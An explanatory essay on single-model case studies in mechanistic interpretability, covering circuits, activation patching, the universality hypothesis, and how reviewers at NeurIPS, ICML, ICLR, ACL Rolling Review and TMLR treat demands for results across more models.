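# Single-model case studies in interpretability and reviewers' demands for results across models

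## Circuits, case studies and the call for more models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out how a neural network produces its output by taking the network apart and testing what the parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists practical aims that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing a system's behaviour from the inside, and predicting how a system will act in new situations.

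Much of what the field knows in detail comes from single-model case studies, each a close analysis of how one trained network produces one behaviour. Reviewers at machine learning conferences often respond to these studies by asking authors to show the finding on more models, architectures or datasets. This generality demand can stop authors from claiming too much, but it can also take time away from deeper analysis.

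### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts these gradually to improve the outputs. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what procedure they implement.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the design for non-experts. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, always from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds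 of component add their results to a running total:

vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every component adds to the same running total, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a block in layer 9.

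The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. Researchers suspect that only some of them matter for any given behaviour. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off at "Mr D". At the position of "urs", one head records that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

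### Testing what a component causes

A head may be active while the model produces a behaviour and still contribute nothing to it. A blunt way to test this is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's output, usually by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many texts, and see whether the behaviour breaks. But the output carries many kinds of information at once, and ablation destroys all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component would damage the answer whether the component registers that the sentence is in English, that the subject is the Colosseum, or that the sentence states a location.

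Activation patching is more selective. Researchers replace the component's output with the output that the same component gave on a different, carefully chosen text:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the output of each component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
3. Check how the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
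4. Repeat for every component of interest.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark, since that is the only difference between the two sentences. The same procedure finds components that carry information about the language if an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence replaces the Louvre sentence.

Researchers can patch in either direction, and a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why the choice matters. In this example, a hypothetical two-layer model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The circuit consists only of a head in the lower layer, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the upper layer, which responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize".

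One experiment takes the working run on "Nobel Peace" and patches in outputs from a run on random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. The reverse experiment starts with the run on random words and restores one correct output at a time. Restoring the head does nothing, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" without "Peace". Restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, because its correct output already incorporates the results of all earlier components. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would find the neuron but miss the head that feeds into it.

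Some real networks contain backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher ablates the head that normally performs the task, and then partly compensate for its loss. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite put the compensation at about 70 per cent, so a plain ablation would make an important head look minor. Patching one component at a time can also miss effects that depend on several components together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives this limit mathematically for idealised cases. Even within the same model, a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that the researchers used.

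Researchers test a candidate circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and comparing what remains with the full model. The closer the match, the more faithful the circuit. Rai and colleagues list two further checks, one for whether every component in the circuit is needed and one for whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses.

### What a case study takes

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, training data and initial weights. Developers draw the initial weights at random, and a number called the seed determines which weights they get. Training with a different seed but the same architecture and training data produces a model with different final weights.

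A single-model case study examines one behaviour in one model. A well-known example explains how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Rai and colleagues break the work into five steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour that the model performs reliably and builds a set of prompts for it, decides which components to treat as units, finds the ones that matter for that behaviour, works out what each does, and evaluates the resulting circuit.

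Finding the components by hand is laborious. The smallest GPT-2 has more than 11,000 connections to consider, because each component can take input from any earlier one. Software now automates much of this search, for instance by cutting connections one at a time and discarding those whose removal barely changes the output. The researcher still has to interpret the resulting list of parts by looking at how each one behaves, guessing its function, predicting what will break without it, and starting again when the prediction fails. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single heads and neurons often have several unrelated roles, so a description that fits one set of prompts can fail on another.

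*Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), shows how far the study of a single model can go. It draws on what they call thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in one image-recognition network, InceptionV1. They offered seven lines of evidence that one family of neurons detects curves. They tested the neurons on natural and synthetic images, rotated the images to see which neuron responded next, and read the detection procedure off the weights. They also built a curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

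Very little of this work carries over to a second model. As Trott notes, the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job even in a sister model. The researcher has to repeat both the search and the interpretation. The prompts may also need rebuilding, since each model splits text into tokens in its own way. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. If the second model performs the behaviour poorly, it may have no clear mechanism to compare.

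Code is another obstacle to testing more models. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90 per cent of them. Many of the failures came from loading the model or from arrays of the wrong shape. AI agents can now run such projects from start to finish, which should make it easier to add a second model, but somebody still has to verify the results.

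### The universality hypothesis

The value of studying a second model depends on how similar neural networks are internally. Olah and colleagues proposed universality as one of three "speculative claims" about these networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle.

"Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form across models, as anecdotal. The paper reports curve detectors in four vision networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with detectors for places where fine texture meets coarse. A proper test, according to the paper, would need to establish that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights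 connects them in each. Olah and his coauthors suspected that the hypothesis was true but could not tell whether simple visual features were typical or an exception.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality is false, circuits research would survive but become a different kind of research. They compared this to biology in a world where every species had cells with entirely different parts, and asked whether biologists there would study cells in general or only the cells of a few important species. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others again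 for each model.

Universality matters for language models for much the same reason. Rai and colleagues observe that many circuit studies used toy or small models. If universality holds, researchers can use those findings to learn something about the large models people use; otherwise, they need to investigate each model and task separately.

### How a conference reviews a paper

In machine learning, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Three of the largest, NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR, have similar review procedures. Several reviewers, who do not know the authors' names, read the paper and write reports. At NeurIPS and ICML they also give an overall score from 1 to 6, and both scales list limited evaluation as a reason for a middling score. The authors then have a short time to reply. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers,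 weighs the reviews and replies and recommends a decision, which more senior chairs confirm.

| Conference | Period for replies and discussion | What authors may submit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | March 24 to April 7 | Two of three discussion rounds, 5,000 characters each | April 30 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | July 22 to August 3 | 10,000 characters per review; new results but no revised paper | September 24 |
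| ICLR 2027 | October 29 to November 11, 2026 | Comments and a revised paper; reviewers may ignore large changes | December 9, 2026 |

NeurIPS authors who received a reviewer's demand for results on more models on July 22 had five days before their first reply was due and twelve before the discussion closed. That is enough time to run an automated search on a second model, but rarely enough to interpret the results if the original analysis took months. Authors can send a quick and shallow check, argue that the experiment is unnecessary, or give up on this round and do the work properly.

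Giving up on a submission can delay a paper by months. ICLR does not accept papers under review elsewhere, and it closed to new papers on September 16, eight days before NeurIPS announced its decisions. Authors who waited for a rejection from NeurIPS therefore missed the ICLR deadline, and ICML's last deadline fell at the end of January.

NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs tell authors before the reply period which concerns are critical. One example of a concern that authors can set aside is a request for an extra experiment that the chair considers irrelevant.

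### What the two sides fear

Researchers who press for more models fear that a quirk of one network will be reported as true of all of them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns of cherry-picked examples and of "interpretability illusions", explanations that look right at first but fail on broader data. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, until a third paper showed that each was partly correct and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. This is a good reason to distrust a single study, but a weaker argument for requiring results across models, because the problem was in the methods and testing more models might not have exposed it.

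Bai and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often identify a mechanism in one model and one task, while researchers want insights that hold across architectures. So their automated reviewer tests whether a paper's findings hold on a new model.

Defenders of case studies fear that broad, shallow work will displace understanding. Olah and colleagues argued that interpretability could adopt the standards of natural science and study a network as a biologist studies an organism. Claims about a small circuit can be refuted, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They accepted that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model.

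On this view, demanding generality takes time away from rigour. A team that must cover five models in the time it had for one will be tempted to run only the automated search on each. It would then report that similar parts matter in all five networks but explain little about what those parts do. Lan and colleagues' own recommendations lend this view some support. Their general safeguards are broader and counterfactual inputs, full reporting of negative cases, comparison with random baselines, and causal interventions, and a researcher can apply all of them to one trained model.

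Reviewers and authors disagree partly about what a given paper claims. The same experiments can be used to support "GPT-2 small does it this way" and "language models do it this way." These claims differ in their reference class, the set of models a claim is about. Reference class is part of a claim's scope, which also includes the inputs and conditions for which the authors say the finding holds. A reviewer who reads the broader claim will want more models, which an author who meant the narrower one will consider unnecessary. Trott complains that the field has no clear principles for moving from the narrower claim to the broader one, and that researchers seldom specify which population of models they mean or why the model they studied should represent it.

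## What review guidelines say and what reviewers ask for

Whether a paper needs a second model depends on what it claims, and some venues have written this into their rules. The most detailed rules come from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main conferences in natural language processing. Its guidelines list poor reasons for criticising a paper and, separately, common faults in papers. Reviewers who want more models and authors who resist can both find support in these lists.

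### Six rules at ACL Rolling Review

The list of poor reasons grew out of authors' complaints about reviews. It had 14 entries when *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) adapted it for that year's ACL conference, and it now has 16. ACL Rolling Review later added the list of faults in papers to balance the first. Six entries are relevant to requests for more models.

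| Entry | Rule | Effect on the demand |
|---|---|---|
| H10 | Testing on a single language other than English is not a weakness in itself | Restrains it |
| H13 | An extra experiment is only a suggestion unless the claim needs it | Restrains it |
| H14 | A comparison with a closed model must bear directly on the claim | Restrains it |
| H16 | A limitation that the authors admit is not automatically a reason to reject | Restrains it |
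| M4 | Authors must say why they chose their models and benchmarks, and the reason must fit the claims | Supports it |
| R2 | The sample must represent the population that the claim is about | Supports it |

Under most of these rules, a missing experiment matters only if the claim depends on it. More generally, the guidelines say that reviewers can call almost any paper incomplete without X, but that the criticism "is only valid if the argument that is being made depends on X".

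Suppose a paper traces how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, and a reviewer would like to see the same circuit in Llama. Under H13, that request belongs in the suggestions box if the abstract attributes the circuit to GPT-2 small. But if the abstract attributes it to language models in general, the reviewer can invoke R2. The guidelines' examples of that fault include treating language models of a certain size as if they stood for all language models.

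M4 applies even to narrow claims, and the author's reason for choosing a model has to suit the conclusion. Being small enough to analyze in detail is a better reason for using GPT-2 small in a paper about how to find circuits than in one about how today's largest models reason. M4 also protects the author, since merely preferring different models is not a valid complaint from a reviewer.

H14 matters a great deal for circuit research because outsiders cannot patch activations in a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, so they usually cannot meet a request to repeat the analysis there. ACL Rolling Review also objects to the assumption behind many such requests, that only the "best" models are worth studying.

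No entry mentions papers that study a single model. H10 is the closest parallel, but only part of it applies. It says that results from English alone also leave doubt about whether they hold for other languages, and that work on any one language has practical value. A method that works only for German is still useful to German speakers, but hardly anyone outside research uses GPT-2 small. A finding about that model therefore needs to teach something about methods or about networks in general to be of interest. A model with millions of users is closer to the German case.

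The guidelines require reviewers who consider a further comparison essential to explain why the claim fails without it. Authors can report an unjustified request to the area chair under a code specific to that issue. Reviewers also may not use the reproducibility score to press for more models, because ACL Rolling Review defines reproducibility as getting roughly the same result from the same experiment, and separates it from getting similar results on different models or data.

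Authors must also include a section on limitations, or their paper faces rejection before review. The ACL Rolling Review checklist tells them to reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested only a few datasets or languages or did only a few runs. Under H16, reviewers may not simply copy the limitations that authors admit to into the list of weaknesses.

### NeurIPS and its five types of paper

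NeurIPS (2026) makes a similar demand in its mandatory submission checklist. Claims should match the results and "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". The checklist does not set a minimum number of models. An author who tested one network can meet the requirement by stating that the result may not hold elsewhere, and NeurIPS promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

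Reviewers judge significance as well as evidence, and a modest claim can look unimportant. An author who narrows a claim from "language models" to "GPT-2 small" settles whether the evidence supports it, but also gives the reviewer less reason to care about it.

In 2026 NeurIPS began asking authors to assign their paper to one of five contribution types, which change how reviewers apply the criteria. As NeurIPS describes them:

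- **General** covers most submissions.
- **Theory** is for papers that contribute mainly analysis and proofs, and reviewers may not mark them down for lacking experiments.
- **Use-Inspired** is for work designed around the needs of a specific real-world application.
- **Concept & Feasibility** is for a highly novel idea whose scope exceeds what one paper can validate.
- **Negative Results** is for papers that explain a surprising failure or impossibility.

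None of the five is for case studies. Concept & Feasibility looks the most promising, because it explicitly allows a paper's idea to be broader than its experiments. One of NeurIPS's examples is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new kind of architecture. Its experiments used variations on a standard set of handwritten digits and were not meant to cover every task or every version of the design.

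This type of paper has a high bar for originality, and reviewers expect the idea to have the potential to change how the field works. A case study could qualify if it introduced a new way of taking networks apart and used one model to show that the method works. The typical case study would struggle because it applies known methods to a new behaviour. A careful account of one circuit is almost the opposite of what reviewers expect here, since it makes a small claim and may support it completely.

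NeurIPS also describes this type of paper in two ways. The reviewer guidelines require strong support for all claims and contrast these papers with workshop papers, where ideas may be only partly supported. The NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers describes a "high-risk, high-reward idea with preliminary results". An author who relied on the handbook might submit an early result to a reviewer who expects a finished one, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

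Most case studies therefore belong under General. That is where NeurIPS puts the 2019 paper on the lottery ticket hypothesis, an experimental study of small subnetworks inside larger ones. The criteria for General papers leave room for in-depth studies. "Unique conclusions about existing data" can count as significance, and originality does not require a new method. But the criteria include no guidance on how many networks are enough, so reviewers decide.

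The Use-Inspired category may suit some safety work better. One of the examples NeurIPS gives is a climate model tested on "a single, well-chosen dataset", which was enough because the application determined which dataset mattered. The same reasoning could apply to an audit of one deployed AI system, if people outside the research community need the answer.

### A journal that lets authors shrink the claim

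*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has less demanding criteria for importance. Its *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions: whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A reviewer who is unsure about the second question should assume the answer is yes. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel".

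When a paper's claims go beyond its evidence, reviewers often ask for more experiments. TMLR explicitly allows authors to reduce their claims instead, an option that ACL Rolling Review leaves implicit. For a case study, this can mean an hour of rewriting instead of weeks of work on a second model. The smaller claim should not lead to rejection, as it could at NeurIPS, because TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* direct editors to accept papers that meet the two criteria even if the contribution is modest.

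TMLR could still reject a paper with a narrow claim if it wouldn't interest the journal's readers. The journal gives the example of a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments without producing "generalizable insights". The finding may concern one network, but somebody working on other networks should be able to learn from it.

TMLR takes submissions throughout the year, and authors may revise the paper during the discussion. Authors who decide to study a second model are less likely to run into the deadlines that make a reviewer's request for one so difficult to meet at a conference. Some TMLR papers are also selected for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

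### How often reviewers ask for extra experiments

The best evidence on reviewers' habits comes from Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*. They take the term "lazy thinking" from Anna Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein's 2021 reviewing guidelines, where it means dismissing a paper by rule of thumb instead of analysing it. They started with 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review in 2022. One of these reviewers complained that testing only on German left doubts about other languages.

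GPT-4 extracted 1,776 passages that might be lazy thinking, each one to five sentences long, from the parts of the reviews that listed weaknesses. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of them, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. They used 16 labels for kinds of lazy thinking, plus one for passages with nothing wrong and one for passages that gave too little information to judge.

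The most common kind was "Extra Experiments", a request for more experiments without proper justification. Complaints about novelty came second, and complaints about language errors third. Purkayastha and colleagues attribute the demand for experiments to the field's shift towards machine learning, where researchers expect extensive testing.

The labels are hard to apply, even for experienced reviewers. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. They improved the instructions twice and then had new annotators repeat the exercise.

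| Instructions | Original annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines alone | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| With material from an earlier conference's guidelines | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| With worked examples as well | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The original annotators agreed fairly well on which passages were harmless. They had more trouble agreeing on which kind of lazy thinking a bad passage contained, so any ranking of the kinds is less certain. The disagreement also suggests that the 2022 guidelines were too vague for reviewers to apply consistently to their own reviews.

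The use of GPT-4 to select passages adds further uncertainty. Three annotators checked 100 of the extracted passages and found that about a quarter were not lazy thinking. All 100 came from GPT-4's own selection, so the check could not have found any passages it missed, although the study reports that it missed none. If GPT-4 detects requests for experiments more easily than subtler kinds of dismissal, those requests will look more common than they are.

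The annotators also saw the review but not the paper, so they could tell whether a reviewer had justified a request, but not whether the paper's claim depended on the experiment, which is the test in the guidelines. Some requests labeled "Extra Experiments" may have been reasonable but poorly explained. The label covers every sort of experiment, so the dataset does not show how many reviewers wanted more models. The dataset is also limited to language processing papers from a year when detailed circuit analysis was still new in that field.

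Purkayastha and colleagues also cite a figure of 24.3 per cent from *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023). Authors at that conference could flag problems with the reviews they received, and the figure is the share of those problems that involved rules of thumb of any kind, such as "not novel" or "too simple". It is easy to misread as the share of reviews that ask for extra experiments. The flagged rules of thumb amounted to 678 reviews, or 5.4 per cent of the total, and the report does not break them down further.

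The true rate of bad reviews could be higher or lower than the flagged rate. Authors have a motive to flag negative reviews, and area chairs thought many complaints were not fully justified, but some authors withdrew their papers without complaining. Authors also flagged 152 reviews for not matching the paper's type of contribution, which could include reviews that judged a case study as if it were a new product.

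The same report gives reason to doubt that written rules alone change much. ACL 2023 told reviewers not to expect exhaustive experiments from short papers, and gave these papers a separate definition of soundness and a separate quota. Reviewers still scored them lower than long papers. The main conference accepted 16.5 per cent of short papers and 23.5 per cent of long ones. In the exit survey, 13.4 per cent of responding reviewers said they would probably never find time for training in any format.

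Reviewers may respond better to comments on their own reviews. In an experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, people rewrote reviews with or without labels pointing out lazy thinking. Judges found the reviews rewritten with labels more comprehensive and more useful to authors.

### Generalization as a value

Authors have learned to expect these demands. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted every quality that the papers' authors treated as desirable. Generalization appeared in 89 per cent of the papers, second only to performance at 96 per cent and ahead of novelty at 77 per cent.

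Birhane and colleagues consider such papers good evidence of what reviewers want, because authors write them to win reviewers' approval. But "generalization" in machine learning usually means that a trained model performs well on data it has not seen. A paper can praise a model for this without showing that the paper's own findings hold for other models. The 89 per cent figure therefore shows a general taste for breadth but is weak evidence of how reviewers treat a study of a circuit in one network.

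Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They used software to identify values from wording, such as a claim that a method works in a variety of tasks. They found that abstracts in computer vision emphasise performance, generalizability and novelty, while those on operating systems emphasise efficiency and performance. If reviewers share the values of their field, a computer vision specialist may demand more breadth from an interpretability paper than a systems researcher would.

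These two studies differ on the same trade-off between depth and breadth that divides interpretability researchers. Birhane and colleagues chose a small set of revealing papers and left others to test whether the pattern held more widely. They had tried automatic labelling, but it missed subtly expressed values. Jiang and colleagues accepted that weakness so they could study a sample more than 2,000 times as large, and they based their list of ten values on the earlier close reading.

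### What acceptance decisions reveal

At ACL 2023, interpretability papers had a slightly higher acceptance rate than other papers. If reviewers often rejected them for being too narrow, their rate might have been lower. Rogers and colleagues compared acceptance rates for 3,847 papers, counting acceptance to either the main conference or its companion publication, *Findings*. Authors labeled their own papers by contribution type and could pick more than one.

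| Contribution type | Share of papers | Acceptance rate | Rate for all other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction study | 2.1% | 66.3% | 46.5% |
| Theory | 3.8% | 56.9% | 46.5% |
| Interpretability | 25.3% | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Engineering experiment | 61.5% | 46.7% | 47.3% |

This is weak evidence about case studies. A quarter of all papers counted as interpretability, and many of them probably compared several models. The conference had also tried to find reviewers interested in each paper's type of contribution, which other venues may not do.

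A direct test would compare acceptance rates for papers that studied different numbers of models. The closest analysis in the ACL 2023 report included the number of languages, which had no significant effect on the outcome, but not the number of models. The factors it did include explained very little, so the null result for languages is a poor guide to whether the number of models matters.

Conferences have accepted detailed studies of small networks. In 2023 ICLR accepted the study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name and another of how a small transformer learns modular addition. In 2024 NeurIPS accepted a study of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. These acceptances don't show how often reviewers asked for more models or how many similar papers were rejected.

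Accepted papers are a biased sample for measuring how often reviewers ask for more models, because the request affects which papers are accepted. Suppose reviewers ask for more models in 60 of 100 single-model papers, and the conference accepts 15 of those 60 and 25 of the other 40. Anyone who read the reviews of the 40 accepted papers would find the request in 15 of them, or 38 per cent, when the true rate was 60 per cent. The request would also look harmless, because every paper in the sample was accepted.

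Authors' reactions further skew the evidence. Some add a second model before they submit because they expect reviewers to ask for one, and others add one after a rejection and publish elsewhere, so the published paper no longer looks like a single-model study. Others withdraw their papers. Authors withdrew about 100 papers from ACL 2023 after review, and Rogers and colleagues could not tell whether these authors had accepted the criticism or given up on persuading the reviewers.

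TMLR offers a less biased record because rejected and withdrawn submissions stay public, but a researcher using it would still have to allow for chance. NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate sets of reviewers in 2014 and again in 2021. *ACL’23 Peer Review Process* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) summarises the results, reporting that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected with different reviewers. A single rejection or request for more models may therefore reflect the choice of reviewers more than any policy of the field.

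### Replications and other places to publish

One team could publish a detailed study of one network and leave others to repeat it on more models to test whether the findings generalize. This works only if the teams that repeat the study get credit.

Neel Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, most of them in interpretability. Nanda considers rigorous, large-scale replications of shaky results valuable and novel because they change what researchers should believe, but thinks many reviewers disagree. If Nanda is right, reviewers ask each author for evidence of generality while discouraging the separate studies that would provide it.

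By contrast, reproduction studies had the highest acceptance rate of any contribution type at ACL 2023, although they made up only about 80 of 3,847 papers. This and the earlier observation could both be true if researchers expect replications to fare badly and submit only unusually strong ones. The two observations also concern different groups of reviewers, and ACL's attempt to match reviewers with types of contribution may have helped reproduction studies.

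TMLR welcomes replications that test how far a published method generalizes, and it awards a certificate to those that add substantial analysis. It discourages rerunning work that others have already reproduced. It also considers papers written entirely by AI, with little human involvement, unlikely to meet its standards at present, so researchers cannot leave such replications to AI agents.

Researchers can also avoid the demand for results across models by publishing elsewhere. Workshops take unfinished work, and TMLR allows authors to submit a fuller version later if the workshop does not formally publish its papers. Companies can publish on their own websites, where there is no page limit and no anonymous reviewer can insist on a second model. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a long study of the mechanisms inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

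This is easier for established researchers than for newcomers, whose careers can benefit substantially from a first paper at a major conference. Nanda advises junior colleagues to do the best science they can, adapt it to reviewers' tastes at the end, and undo any harmful changes before posting the paper online. Self-published work also counts for less in later reviews. Under ACL Rolling Review's rules, failing to mention a replication that is available only online is not a serious weakness in a paper.

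## What a study of one model can show in principle

A study of one network can be enough for some conclusions and hopeless for others, however careful the work is.

### Claims that one model can settle

If researchers found a circuit for adding two-digit numbers in GPT-2 small, they could use the same experiments to argue for several different claims.

| Claim | Is one model enough? |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small adds numbers with this circuit | Yes, for the kinds of prompts tested |
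| A transformer can learn to add this way | Yes |
| It is false that language models only memorise sums | Yes |
| Training GPT-2 small again would produce this circuit | No, this takes several seeds |
| Most language models add this way | No, this takes a varied sample of models |

One transformer that has learned to add this way is enough to show that a transformer can. How much the result matters depends on whether people doubted it beforehand.

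One model can also refute a universal claim. A working addition circuit in GPT-2 small would be a counterexample to the claim that language models only memorise sums, and finding the same circuit in four more models would barely strengthen the refutation. Studying those models might expose a mistake in the analysis, but so might further tests on GPT-2 small.

A study of one model can disprove the claim that no model has a particular circuit by finding that circuit. Failing to find it is weaker evidence against the claim that every model has it, because the search may have missed the circuit, for example if the prompts were unsuitable or backup heads hid the effect of an ablation.

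Researchers can test a description of GPT-2 small without studying other models, but they need a wide range of prompts. A reviewer who doubts the description should ask for harder tests on the same network, such as sums that involve carrying or numbers written as words.

The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished idiographic research, which describes a particular case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Researchers can study the same subject either way. Mapping the addition circuit in GPT-2 small to understand that model is idiographic work. If researchers use the same map as evidence for a conclusion about transformers in general, the work becomes nomothetic, and they need a reason to think that other transformers resemble GPT-2 small.

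### One trained network or the recipe behind it

The smallest generalization from a study of one network is to other networks trained the same way. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact, meaning one particular trained network, and the procedure that created it. The procedure includes the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing starting weights and the measure of error that training reduces. Tests on one network support claims about the artifact, but the same procedure might have produced a network that behaves differently.

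Sellam and colleagues studied Google's BERT, an early transformer that had featured in thousands of research papers. Most published results on such models came from a few downloadable copies. The team trained BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

They then built a system on top of each copy to identify whom a pronoun referred to, and tested whether it relied on stereotypes about jobs. They measured bias as the correlation between the system's gender bias for each of 60 occupations and the actual gender balance in those occupations. Accuracy barely varied between copies, at 62.6 per cent plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Researchers who each studied a different copy could therefore have correctly reported anything from almost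 no bias to a strong bias in their own copy.

The distinction is easy to write down. If *L*(*s*) is the score of the model trained with seed *s*, a claim about an artifact concerns *L*(*s*) for one seed. A claim about the procedure concerns the average over all possible seeds, which researchers estimate from the *n* models they have:

estimated average = [*L*(*s*₁) + *L*(*s*₂) + … + *L*(*s*ₙ)] / *n*

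This estimate is uncertain because there are few seeds and few test examples. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method repeatedly draws random samples of both, recalculates the average each time and uses the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty.

Ignoring either source of uncertainty can make a result look firmer than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the bias using training text with the pronouns swapped. One gave the existing copies extra training, and the other trained new models from scratch. The p-value for the difference was 0.132, above the usual threshold of 0.05, when the analysis allowed for both sources of uncertainty, but 0.005 when it allowed only for the choice of seeds.

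The effect of the extra training was more consistent across models than the original level of bias. The training reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and the bias fell in most of the 25 models. A study of just one of these models would have been a poor guide to how biased BERT models are, but it would probably have shown correctly that the extra training reduces the bias.

These experiments show that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in other ways. They measured behaviour, so they do not show that the 25 models contain different circuits. Even with 25 seeds, they support a claim only about this way of training BERT, not about language models in general.

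### What would have to match in a second model

Researchers who generalize from one recipe to language models in general need to know which models they are generalizing about. The MultiBERTs differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. A claim about language models also has to allow for differences in architecture and training data, the other parts of Trott's definition of a model instance. Nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would look like.

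Trott's missing reference class is the unspecified population of models that a finding is meant to describe. A paper on the addition circuit could be about English-language transformers, transformers of a certain size, or anything that predicts text, and each population calls for a different sample. The models available for study are also a skewed selection, since companies and laboratories built them for their own commercial or research purposes.

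Even with an agreed set of models, researchers need to decide what counts as finding the same circuit twice. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper about Pythia-14M, a very small open model with six layers of four attention heads each. The imagined paper reports two "noun phrase heads", both in layer 4, which connect "quick" and "brown" to "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Head numbers do not correspond across models, so a team studying another model would need some other way to recognise the same heads.

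Trott suggests five ways in which circuits in different models could correspond, inspired by how neuroscientists compare cells in different brains. Applied to the imaginary noun phrase heads, they might look like this:

- Functional: ablating the heads in either model makes it lose track of which adjectives belong to which noun.
- Developmental: the heads appear in both models after about two billion tokens of training.
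- Positional: the heads are in layer 4 of both models, or two-thirds of the way through both. In a model with 24 layers, the second version would put them in layer 16.
- Relational: in both models, the heads receive input from simpler heads that attend to the previous token.
- Configurational: the heads' weights fall in the same region of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary. Two circuits can do the same job in different ways, as the wings of bats and insects do, so a match on several axes is better evidence that the mechanisms are really alike. Induction heads, for instance, match on every axis except the configurational one, which Trott believes nobody has examined.

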